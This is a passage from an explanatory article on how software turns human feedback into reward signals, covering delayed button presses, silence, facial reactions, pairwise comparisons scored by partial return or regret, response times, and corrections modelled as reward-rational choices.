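Nine people each trained a player for 15 minutes, after a practice session. On average, the players outscored their teachers within seven minutes and a professional game tester by the end. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same screens, and their players learned nothing useful, which Warnell and colleagues attribute to the linear model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the new delay rule, because the network, the encoder and the stored feedback changed too. The assumed delays ranged from 0.2 to 4 seconds and the game ran at about 20 steps a second, so each press applied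 to about 76 steps.

### Feedback on a whole task or on the next move

TAMER's delay formula assumes that a press refers to a single step and that only the timing is uncertain. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this will sometimes be wrong. If the worker waits until the jar is on the shelf and then presses thumbs-down because the whole delivery was slow, a delay window applies the negative feedback only to the last second of the delivery.

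A designer who knows that the worker is judging whole deliveries can train the reward model so that its predictions for all the steps add up to the label. The designer can't tell from one such label which step was at fault, but if two deliveries differ only in the placement and get opposite labels, the placement must explain the difference. The interface can also narrow what each label covers. In the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, Pac-Man stood still after every move so that the volunteers could judge that move before the next one.

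Delay weighting gives no credit to steps that begin after the press, so it always misassigns feedback about future behaviour. Thomaz and Breazeal found such feedback in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), where participants used rewards to guide a simulated robot's next actions. If the robot has stopped at a junction facing aisle 3 and the worker presses thumbs-up to urge it on, the software rewards it for stopping.

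Thomaz and Breazeal responded by letting the robot accept guidance, and in a second user study, learning improved significantly on several measures. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi explain that in Sophie's Kitchen, the simulated kitchen used for these experiments, the teacher points out an object on the screen and the robot tries actions that lead to it. Cederborg and colleagues cite a later experiment that gave people a separate button for motivating the learner. This made them less likely to use the evaluation button for encouragement, so the remaining presses were closer to what the learning algorithm assumed, and performance improved.

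### What silence means

TAMER learns nothing from a teacher's silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that this discards information, because many teachers are silent more often after correct actions than after incorrect ones, or the reverse.

Suppose the worker stays silent after 60% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones, and the robot's latest action had a 50% chance of being right. After silence, Bayes' rule gives:

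P(right | silence) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

A second silence after the same action raises the probability that the action was right to 0.9. If the worker instead usually praises right actions and ignores wrong ones, the first silence would lower that probability to 0.25. If the worker is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions, silence doesn't change the probability.

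The full model also allows for mistakes. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, then stays silent with probability μ₊ if the action seemed right and μ₋ if it seemed wrong:

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

With μ₊ = 0.6, μ₋ = 0.2 and an error rate of 10%, the two probabilities become 0.56 and 0.24, and one silence raises the robot's estimate only to 0.70. (Loftin and colleagues estimated an error rate of 8.5% among their volunteers.)

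The software rarely knows a teacher's habits in advance. Loftin and colleagues built one learner, SABL, that needs this information and another, I-SABL, that infers it. If explicit feedback has already established the right action in some situations, I-SABL can see how often the teacher stays silent there after right and wrong actions. It then chooses the action with the highest score in each situation:

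score = α(approvals − disapprovals) + β(silences)

The weight β is positive if silence tends to follow right actions and negative if it tends to follow wrong ones. For a teacher known to have the habits and error rate above, α is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 and β is ln(0.56/0.24) ≈ 0.85, so one thumbs-up counts as much as between two and three silences.

In a test with simulated teachers, the learner had to identify which of 192 possible policies the teacher wanted on a 15-by-15 grid. The table shows how the average number of steps this took depended on the choice of assumption.

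| Learner's assumption | Teacher responds to both | Teacher mostly praises | Teacher mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the habit (I-SABL) | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| Responds to both | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| Mostly praises | 67 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 66 | Usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence (in effect, the second row) made learning slow with the one-sided teachers, but it still worked. Interpreting silence as the opposite of what the teacher meant usually prevented any learning.

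Loftin and colleagues also ran two studies with volunteers, many of them dog trainers. Participants taught a virtual dog to run towards rats that appeared at 12 points around a field. In 125 of 227 training sessions, people usually praised right moves and ignored wrong ones, so silence was a sign of a mistake. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both, and in only six they mostly punished.

In the first study, SABL learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numerical reward. This version of SABL assumed equal rates of silence, so its lead did not come from interpreting silence. The second study tested the effect of interpreting silence, and I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, against 23% for SABL. The two were about equally fast up to 75% accuracy, perhaps because I-SABL first needs some explicit feedback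 to work out the teacher's habits.

The benefit of interpreting silence depends on the teacher. When Loftin and colleagues gave the task to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the workers responded often to both right and wrong moves in 151 of the 178 sessions with the dog, which left less silence to interpret. Some volunteers also changed their habits partway through. Because the dog was new to the task, one volunteer ignored its early mistakes but punished later ones, so silence had two meanings within one session. I-SABL assumes that a teacher's habits stay fixed, so it would have averaged over the two.

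Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, and the learner did better when the software counted silence as approval. This held even for volunteers whom the researchers had told that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. However, the recorded moves were better than random ones, and labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad". When most moves are right, a move that gets no feedback can still be probably right even if silence is mild evidence against it. For example, if 80% of moves are right and a teacher ignores 20% of right moves and 60% of wrong ones, silence lowers the probability that a move is right only from 0.80 to 0.57. The result is therefore compatible with Loftin's praise-focused teachers, despite the apparent conflict, and it doesn't establish that people mean silence as approval.

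Instructions did not reliably settle what silence meant either. Cederborg and colleagues showed the volunteers mirror images of games they had already judged, this time telling them how silence would be interpreted. When silence was to mean "good", the average score of the resulting learners fell from 462 to 447 on one board and from 413 to 371 on the other, while scores hardly changed when it was to mean "bad".

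### Facial reactions and brain signals

A worker who presses no feedback button may still wince when a jar falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested whether software can learn from such reactions when people are not trying to teach. Earlier systems had asked people to teach through facial expressions. In this study, 17 people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid them in proportion to the taxi's earnings so they would care about the outcome, and told them only that the study was recording their reactions for research.

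Since the researchers knew the true reward for every event, they could train a network to predict it from head movements and facial muscle activity. The network had no information about what the taxi was doing, so it could in principle work on other tasks. Its input covered video from before and after each event, because people react late and also anticipate events. The researchers chose the length of this window by testing many settings on the data, whereas TAMER's designers had to assume a delay.

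Even people found the faces hard to read. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects' identities hidden and tried to rank the three objects by reward. Five beat chance on average, but only one by a statistically significant margin. The network also beat chance on new recordings of the same 17 people.

A live test involved 10 observers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The software used their reactions to update its estimate of which objects were valuable, and the taxi drove accordingly. Nine of the ten taxis earned more than a taxi that moved at random, which is a weak baseline. In seven sessions, the software's final estimate favoured a reward ranking that leads to the best driving.

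Cui and colleagues then applied the network to a real robot arm that sorted cans for recycling. People seemed to react to whole actions, such as picking up and placing an object, which lasted longer than the network's window, so the researchers averaged its output over each whole movement. After they also averaged across observers, the resulting ranking of eight movements correlated fairly well with the true ranking (Kendall's τ = 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). This result used the combined reactions of a group, and one observer's face may be a much poorer guide.

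All the observers sat in an isolated room and watched the learner closely. In a warehouse, the software would also have to work out whether a frown was a reaction to the robot. Smiles are ambiguous too, since people smile from frustration as well as satisfaction. Cui and colleagues also warn that companies could use the method to read people's reactions to advertising or political messages without their consent, and that people who know about the system could fake reactions to manipulate it.

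Brain signals have more regular timing than button presses. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes error-related potentials, changes in the brain's electrical activity that occur when a person makes or sees a mistake. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive one at 200 to 500 milliseconds, so the software has a much narrower window to search. Other brain activity adds noise to the recordings, however. The clear peaks in the paper's example come from averaging 185 trials, whereas a robot that learns as it works gets one recording of each mistake.

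## How a choice between two behaviours becomes a reward label

A teacher who compares two recorded clips doesn't have to respond while the behaviour is happening, and can watch both clips again before choosing. Each choice is linked to the clips shown, so the software needs no delay window. But one choice covers every step in both clips, so the software has to infer which rewards for the individual steps would explain it.

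Most systems that learn from comparisons use the same short formula to turn a choice into a reward label. The formula needs a score for each clip, usually the total reward within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge clips by a different standard, so the same choice should teach the learner something different.

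### The standard conversion

The software first codes the choice as two numbers. The label is (1, 0) if the teacher prefers clip 1, (0, 1) if the teacher prefers clip 2, and (0.5, 0.5) if the teacher has no preference.

It then needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that the teacher picks clip 1. Let f₁ and f₂ be the scores of the two clips under some candidate reward function. The usual assumption is that the probability of picking a clip is proportional to the exponential of its score:

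P(1 preferred) = exp(f₁) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(f₁) gives the logistic form:

P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(f₂ − f₁)) = logistic(f₁ − f₂)

The probability that the teacher picks a clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores. Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises the better clip's chance to 73%, two points to 88%, and four points to 98%. Economists and psychologists use the same rule for human choices in general, and machine learning researchers often call the two-option version the Bradley–Terry model. Some versions multiply the difference by a rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the teacher picks the better option. When comparisons are the only data, the parameter is redundant, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every reward.

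Finally, the software compares the prediction with the label (μ₁, μ₂), using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −μ₁ log P(1 preferred) − μ₂ log P(2 preferred)

If the model gave clip 1 a 0.88 probability of being picked, the loss is 0.13 if the teacher picked it and 2.13 if the teacher picked clip 2. Training adjusts the reward function to reduce the sum of these losses over all pairs. The teacher never gives a number for any step, and the rewards are the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable.

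### Three ways to score a clip

The formula doesn't specify how to score a clip. A pair of clips adapted from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of score matters. A delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin (which it can collect only once) and gains 50 at the goal, where the task ends. It starts five moves from the goal. In clip A, it drives three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the goal and collects nothing.

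A clip's partial return is the sum of the rewards within it. Clip A scores −3 + 2 = −1 and clip B scores −3, so A has the higher partial return.

Regret measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

regret = sum over all steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

V\*(s) is the highest total reward the van can still expect from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the highest it can expect after taking action a there. From the start, the best plan is to drive straight to the goal, which earns 50 − 5 = 45. At the end of clip A, the van is eight moves away and can still earn 42. Adding the −1 from the clip gives 41, which is 4 less than the best plan's 45, so the regret is 4. At the end of clip B, the van can still earn 48. Adding the −3 from the clip gives 45, so the regret is 0.

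Each term of the sum is the negative of the optimal advantage. This advantage is never above zero because it compares an action with the best possible one, rather than with the learner's average as in COACH.

Change in expected return adds the partial return to the difference between the van's prospects at the end and at the start:

change in expected return = partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start)

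For clip A this is −1 + 42 − 45 = −4, and for clip B it is −3 + 48 − 45 = 0.

| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Predicted probability that the teacher prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 | 0.88 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Change in expected return | −4 | 0 | 0.02 |

Change in expected return always equals negative regret when nothing depends on chance, but the two can differ when chance is involved. Suppose a player pays 1 for a lottery ticket with a one in 1,000 chance of winning 100. Buying the ticket loses 0.9 on average, so it has a regret of 0.9 even if the ticket wins. The change in expected return for a clip with a winning ticket is +99. A teacher who judges outcomes will almost certainly prefer this clip to one in which the player keeps the money. Under the regret model, the teacher prefers keeping the money with a probability of 0.71. Knox and colleagues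 suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is presented in the interface.

### What one label does to the reward function

Suppose the teacher prefers clip B, and the software has already found the true rewards, m = −1 for a move and c = 1 for a coin.

With partial return, clip A scores 3m + 2c and clip B scores 3m. The movement term, 3m, cancels out and the goal appears in neither clip, so the difference is 2c. Only lowering c, the value of a coin, can make "B preferred" more probable. One gradient step with a step size of 0.5 reduces c from 1 to 0.12, and a second label of the same kind reduces it to −0.44. The software now gives coins a negative value, and its estimate of the goal's value has not changed.

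Under the regret model, clip B has a regret of 0 and clip A has a regret of −6m − 2c, as long as driving straight to the goal remains the best plan. The model already gives the teacher's answer a probability of 0.98, so the same gradient step only moves m from −1 to −1.05 and c from 1 to 0.98. This change makes sense, because driving the wrong way is a worse mistake if each move has a larger penalty.

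The teacher's choice was reasonable and the label recorded it correctly. The problem in the partial return case comes entirely from the assumption about what the teacher was comparing.

### Which score fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues tested the two main models on a similar delivery task. A van moved around a 10-by-10 grid with coins, roadblocks and two road surfaces. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, while hitting a sheep lost 50 and ended the delivery. Crowd workers first learned the rules, with the rewards expressed as dollars, and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They could also answer "same" or "can't tell", but the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. After also removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

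Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and see which predicted people's answers better. A model that always predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.69. Partial return reduced this to 0.62 and regret to 0.57, so regret was the better model, but both left much of the variation in the answers unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, which partial return cannot explain.

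The researchers then used the preferences to learn reward functions. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually still did slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial return model's results, and without that batch, that model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

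This task was small enough for the software to estimate regret well, and participants knew the exact payoffs. Teachers who have to form their own idea of a good delivery may be less consistent. The regret model also assumes that people can recognize good decisions. The researchers deliberately made this hard by using a map on which bad driving was easy to spot but the best route usually wasn't, and the regret model still performed better.

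### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

More data cannot always correct for a poor score. Knox and colleagues imagined teachers who follow a preference model exactly and compare every possible pair of clips infinitely many times. The researchers call the model identifiable if every reward function that best fits the teachers' answers leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true one.

The regret model is provably identifiable. A clip has zero regret only if all its decisions are optimal. A reward function that reproduces all the preferences must therefore rank the same clips highest, and those clips contain exactly the optimal actions.

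Partial return fails in three situations. One is a task whose length depends on what the learner does. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the total reward of all clips of the same length equally, so the predicted preferences stay the same. In a maze where each move has a reward of −1, a reward function that gives +1 per move therefore fits the teacher's answers equally well. A robot that maximizes this reward will avoid the exit forever. This is the same positive circuits problem, but here it occurs even when the teacher has no bias towards praise.

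Another failure occurs if teachers never make mistakes. Suppose a robot can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with even odds of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. In both cases, a teacher who compares outcomes prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so the robot can't learn the size of the prize from these answers. It could learn this from teachers who sometimes make mistakes, because they would make more of them when two outcomes are close in value.

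Clips with only one step cause the third failure. Their partial return doesn't depend on the discount factor, so the answers can't show how much the teacher cares about later rewards.

### When software mistakes an advantage for a reward

Despite these problems, researchers have trained many successful systems with partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The standard software fits a number to each step so that the sums over clips predict the teacher's choices. If teachers judge by regret, these numbers are optimal advantages. The software then treats them as rewards and searches for behaviour with the highest total.

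In the van example, the exact advantage is 0 for a move towards the goal, −2 for a move away (one point for the move and one for the extra move back), and −1 for a move away that collects a coin. The highest total the van can get is 0, which it gets by driving straight to the goal, as it should. In any task, the best action in every state scores 0, so a learner that maximizes the total always takes the best action, whatever the discount factor. The mistake can even speed up learning, since the van gets useful information after each move, before it reaches the goal.

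However, software only estimates the advantages, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether every estimate is off by the same amount. If every estimate is 1.5 too high, a move away from the goal scores −0.5 and a move back scores +1.5. The van gains a point on each round trip, so it never finishes. If the estimates are too low, a robot may end a task that it should continue.

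Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations with artificial teachers who judged by regret. They compared software that treated the estimates as rewards with software that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the researchers could tell which would do better from whether the task was supposed to end and whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total.

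One remedy is to extend clips past the end of the task with empty steps that earn nothing, which gives the software a fixed zero point. In the simulations, this moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action scores highest. TAMER likewise chooses the action with the highest predicted praise.

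### Why designers still use partial return

Partial return is much easier to compute than regret. Regret depends on the best possible behaviour under the current reward function. Because that function changes at each training step, the software in effect has to solve the task again each time. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a set of policies prepared in advance. This was still slower than computing partial return, the loss was unstable during training, and they expect that preparing a suitable set will be difficult for complex tasks.

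Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that a large body of research already builds on partial return. A designer who uses it can get good results whether teachers judge by rewards or by regret, provided the constant doesn't cause problems. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also describe a way to use regret without working out the best behaviour for each reward function. The method, contrastive preference learning, fits a policy directly to the choices. A designer can also try to train teachers to judge clips according to the model the software uses.

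For language models, choosing between partial return and regret as the score usually makes no practical difference. A rater typically compares two answers to the same prompt, and the software treats each answer as a single action. Partial return is then the reward for that answer. Regret is V\*(prompt) − Q\*(prompt, answer), and V\* cancels out when the two answers are compared, because they share a prompt. Either way, the software fits one number to each prompt-answer pair, so the same program can do both.

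Whether that number is interpreted as a reward or an advantage matters more in a conversation. Suppose a rater prefers a chatbot's clarifying question to an immediate guess. The question is useful because of the answer it makes possible later. If the number is a reward, the chatbot should add up the rewards for all its turns. Knox and colleagues note that developers of several well-known systems instead maximized the number for one turn at a time, without explaining why. If the number is an advantage, this is correct, because the rater has already taken the later turns into account. The two interpretations can also give different results when raters compare whole conversations, which each contain several actions.

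### Ties and sliders

Like a thumbs-down, a choice doesn't record how strongly the teacher feels. Strength matters when a learner has to take risks. For example, if a route is usually faster but sometimes blocked, whether a delivery robot should take it depends on how much the worker values speed and dislikes delays. The strength of a preference can also reveal other preferences the teacher never stated. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of a person who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, and who must therefore prefer B to C.

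In principle, the logistic model can estimate the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. If 88% of answers favour one clip, the model scores it about two points higher. But most large datasets contain each comparison only once, so the software has to estimate strength from similar pairs.

Ties provide some of the missing information. The label (0.5, 0.5) has its lowest loss when the model predicts 50%, so training brings the scores of the two clips closer together. If the model predicts 88%, the loss on a tie is 1.13, compared with a minimum of 0.69. Ties are a slightly awkward fit for the logistic model, which has only two outcomes, one for each clip, and gives a tie no probability. A "can't tell" answer differs from a tie because it may come from a teacher who has a strong preference but couldn't see what happened. Coding it as a tie would then wrongly label the clips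 as equally good.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues replaced the buttons with a slider that runs from −1 (strongly prefer one path) to 1 (strongly prefer the other). They assume that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward, until the difference is large enough that the teacher pushes the slider all the way. For example, if a teacher does this once the difference reaches 8 points, a position of 0.5 means a difference of 4. An ordinary choice would only show that the difference is above zero. The software doesn't know each teacher's limit (8 in this example), so it estimates the limit along with the reward function. It also allows for random error in where teachers put the slider.

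Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with "soft choice", in which the teacher can pick either path or "about equal". In driving simulations, they measured how closely the learned reward aligned with the true one after 20 questions, with 1 being perfect. Using the slider instead of soft choice raised alignment from 0.77 to 0.86 when the software chose informative questions, and from 0.64 to 0.75 when it chose at random. However, the simulated teachers followed the researchers' own model of how people use the slider.

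The researchers then ran two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which participants taught a robot how to serve a drink. After ten questions, the software predicted a participant's later answers better when it had learned from the slider. In the main analysis those later answers were also slider positions, which may have given the slider an advantage. Participants' ratings of the robot's final movement showed no statistically significant difference between the methods. Participants found soft choice easier to use and didn't find the slider significantly more expressive. The pilot tests had shown a lot of random error in slider positions, and Wilde and colleagues suggest that their model of how people use the slider may be inaccurate.

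### Response time as a measure of strength

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and recording the time takes no extra effort from the teacher. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use this with a drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold, a, in favour of one of them. The evidence builds up at an average rate u, the difference in value between the options. The model predicts both the choice and the average time it takes:

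P(first option) = logistic(2au)

average decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au)

The first formula is the logistic preference model again, so the diffusion model adds a prediction about time without changing the one about choices. With a = 1, it gives these values (in arbitrary units of time):

| Difference in value (u) | Probability of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
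| 0.1 | 55% | 0.997 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.987 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

At the top of the table, doubling the difference changes the choices noticeably but hardly affects the time. At the bottom, people nearly always choose the same option, but doubling the difference cuts the time by about half. Time is therefore most useful for strong preferences, where choices alone provide little information. An online shop faces this problem because customers skip most of the products it recommends. How quickly a customer skips a product can help distinguish one they dislike from one they nearly bought.

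If the software codes the two choices as +1 and −1, dividing the average choice by the average decision time gives u/a, the difference in value on a scale that depends on how cautious the person is. Li and colleagues estimate this ratio for each question, then fit a reward function to the results. To test the method, they fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated new answers from it. Software that used both choices and times identified the person's favourite option more reliably than software that used only choices. This shows that the method works for a range of realistic preferences and speeds, but the simulated people always behaved as the model predicts. Li and colleagues warn that response times from crowd workers may be unreliable because the workers' attention varies.

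Their method also needs several answers to the same question in order to calculate an average. With one answer per question, the software has to predict the average time from similar questions, and any error in that prediction carries over into the reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that is less sensitive to such errors:

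loss = [Y − (T − t)r₀ − r·t]²

Y is the choice, coded +1 or −1, and T is the time the person took to choose. The predicted average time is t. The software can get r₀, a rough first estimate of the difference in reward, from the choices alone. It then looks for a better estimate, r.

Suppose the true difference is 2, so the average choice is 0.964 and the average time is 0.482. If the predicted time is 10% too high, dividing the average choice by it gives 1.82, an error of 9%. With the new loss, and a first estimate of the difference that is also 10% too low (1.8), the result is 1.98, an error of only 1%. The middle term of the loss uses the gap between the observed and predicted times to correct most of the error, leaving roughly the product of the two original errors.

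Sawarni and colleagues proved that, for simple linear reward functions, the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their own method grows far more slowly. Their method was also more accurate in tests, including one based on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. But the response times in these tests were simulated, and in the image test another model, rather than people, supplied the preferences.

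*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives another theoretical reason to record response times. It concerns software that adapts to a new person's preferences from a few of their answers, without further training. The paper proves that choices alone are not enough to do this for every possible person, but that choices and response times together are enough if the response times follow the diffusion model.

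### Ranking comparisons by strength

A rater may answer slowly only because the text is long or because they read slowly. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore assume only that, among similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater, faster answers tend to show stronger preferences. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger reward differences for the faster ones.

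Each ranking ends with an artificial item, the anchor, whose score is fixed at 0. Suppose a rater made one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If the reward model puts the preferred option ahead by s₁ in the first comparison and s₂ in the second, the probability of the ranking is:

P = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator comes from the anchor, since exp(0) = 1. The probability is 0.49 with leads of 2 and 1, but 0.22 with leads of 1 and 2. Both pairs of leads predict the rater's two choices correctly, but training favours the pair that gives the faster choice the larger lead. A negative lead, which means predicting the wrong choice, lowers the probability because it puts that comparison below the anchor. For a group with only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary logistic model, so the software can mix comparisons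 with and without a measure of strength.

With simulated choices and times, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match the ordinary method. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared answers from language models. Ranking by these times gave poor results, even within groups that had the same rater and similar text lengths. This is probably because raters also had to record how strong their preference was, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision.

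MultiPref also records whether each preference was "slight" or "clear". Ranking pairs by these labels raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Four people had judged each pair, and treating greater agreement among them as a sign of a stronger preference raised the score by 3.0 points. This method also matched the ordinary method's score with about 30% fewer pairs.

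Measuring agreement takes more labelling, though, because several people have to judge the same pair. Agreement also differs slightly from the strength of one person's preference. Four raters who all slightly prefer the same answer agree completely, while two who love an answer and two who hate it produce a tie. ResponseRank discards ties, whether they come from sharp disagreement or from raters having no strong feelings about the pair.

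## Demonstrations, corrections and mixed kinds of feedback

A worker who sees the robot arm swing a jar too close to a colleague may push the arm aside, guide it through a better movement, or hit the off switch. The logistic formula for comparisons doesn't cover these responses directly, because the worker wasn't choosing between two clips. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the formula by treating every response as a choice among the things the teacher could have done. Software can then learn a single reward function from all these kinds of feedback.

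### Every response as a choice

The designer has to make two decisions for each kind of response. The choice set C contains everything the teacher could have done. The grounding function ψ maps each of these options to a behaviour of the robot, because a reward function can score a path but not a push or a button press. The probability of a response c is then:

P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

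The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, and r is the total reward of a behaviour. The rationality parameter β works as it does for comparisons. When β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and when β is very high the teacher nearly always picks the best option. If the choice set contains only two clips and β = 1, the formula reduces to the one for comparisons.

| Response | Choice set | Behaviour that each option stands for |
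|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the teacher could have shown | The path itself |
| Correction | Every push the teacher could have given at that moment | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Rating | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up: the path the robot took. Down: the path the teacher expected |
| Switching off | Off, or do nothing | Off: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the planned path |

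Corrections need the most complex grounding. The worker moves the arm at only one moment, so the software has to infer the rest of the path. It keeps the start and end of the planned path fixed and smoothly bends the section between them towards the new position.

A thumbs-down is interpreted relative to the path the teacher expected, which fits the evidence that people judge a learner against their expectations, as they did with the virtual dogs. However, the software may never observe that path and then has to estimate it.

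Designers can also disagree about the choice set. For the off switch, Jeon and colleagues include only "off" and "do nothing". *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that the teacher sees the planned path and picks the best moment to stop it. On that assumption, a worker who stops the arm at the fourth step has also decided against stopping it at the third, so the third step was probably acceptable.

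The formula can also handle spoken instructions. The software treats "Don't go into the water" as standing for all paths that stay dry, and averages their rewards. A robot that never moves would obey this instruction, but a person who wanted that could have said "Stay still." Because that instruction is also in the choice set, the software can infer that the person probably wanted something else.

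### What one correction teaches

Suppose for simplicity that the choice set contains only the arm's planned path, worth 3 points, and the corrected path, worth 5. With β = 1, the formula gives the correction a probability of exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(3)), or 88%. With β = 0.1, the probability is 55%.

Suppose the robot initially gives equal probability to this reward function and to one that swaps the two values. After the push, the probability of the first reward function rises to 88% if β is 1, but only to 55% if β is 0.1. At the lower β, the robot assumes the push is nearly random, so it learns less from the same correction.

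To combine several responses, the software multiplies their probabilities, and each kind of response can have its own β. This assumes that the responses are independent once the reward function is fixed. When comparisons are the only data, β only rescales the rewards, but with two kinds of feedback the ratio between their β values affects the result. Suppose the worker demonstrates the first path and later, in a comparison, picks the second. If β is 1 for both responses, they cancel out and the probability that the first path is better returns to 50%. If β is 0.1 for the demonstration and 1 for the comparison, that probability drops to 14%.

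When a worker can choose between kinds of feedback, the choice is also informative. For example, a worker who hits the off switch instead of giving a small push may think that no small push would have been enough. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback a meta-choice and model it with the same formula.

### Options the teacher never considered

The 88% in the example assumes that the worker chose between two paths. If the worker could also have pushed the arm onto a third path worth 7, the probability of choosing the path worth 5 falls to 12%. A robot that includes the third path in the choice set will therefore treat the correction as evidence against that path, which is wrong if the worker never thought of it.

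*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the problem with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet on the shelf that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot's choice set contained only the packet the shopper saw, the purchase would have a probability of 100% under every reward function, and the robot would correctly learn nothing about packaging.

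A different mismatch can teach the robot the opposite of what the teacher wants. Suppose a worker knows two routes to a shelf, both across wet floor, and demonstrates the less wet one. The robot's choice set contains this route and several dry ones, but not the wetter route that the worker rejected. The worker appears to have picked the wettest route in that set, so the robot infers that wet floors are good.

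Freedman and colleagues found this effect in simulations with lava instead of water. They gave a simulated teacher and a robot different choice sets, let the teacher demonstrate its best option, and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the teacher's real options. In at least half the cases of every type, the mismatch caused no loss. The average loss was close to zero when both sets contained the best path. When only the robot's set contained it, the average loss was 0.23 if that set also included all the teacher's options and 2.06 if it lacked some of them. The worst loss in that last group was 24.7, and because there were only 24 cases of each type, a few large losses account for much of the group's average.

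Freedman and colleagues suggest making the robot's choice set too large rather than too small. A large set is more likely to include the bad options that the teacher rejected, and including them prevents the worst reversals. This approach would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's set was already too large.

### A separate rationality parameter for each kind of feedback

Many systems use the same β for every kind of feedback, often 1, although people probably make mistakes at different rates for different kinds. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that demonstrations are often far from optimal because robots are hard to control remotely, have many joints to coordinate, and can be too much for a person to keep track of. A person picking the better of two clips doesn't have to control the robot.

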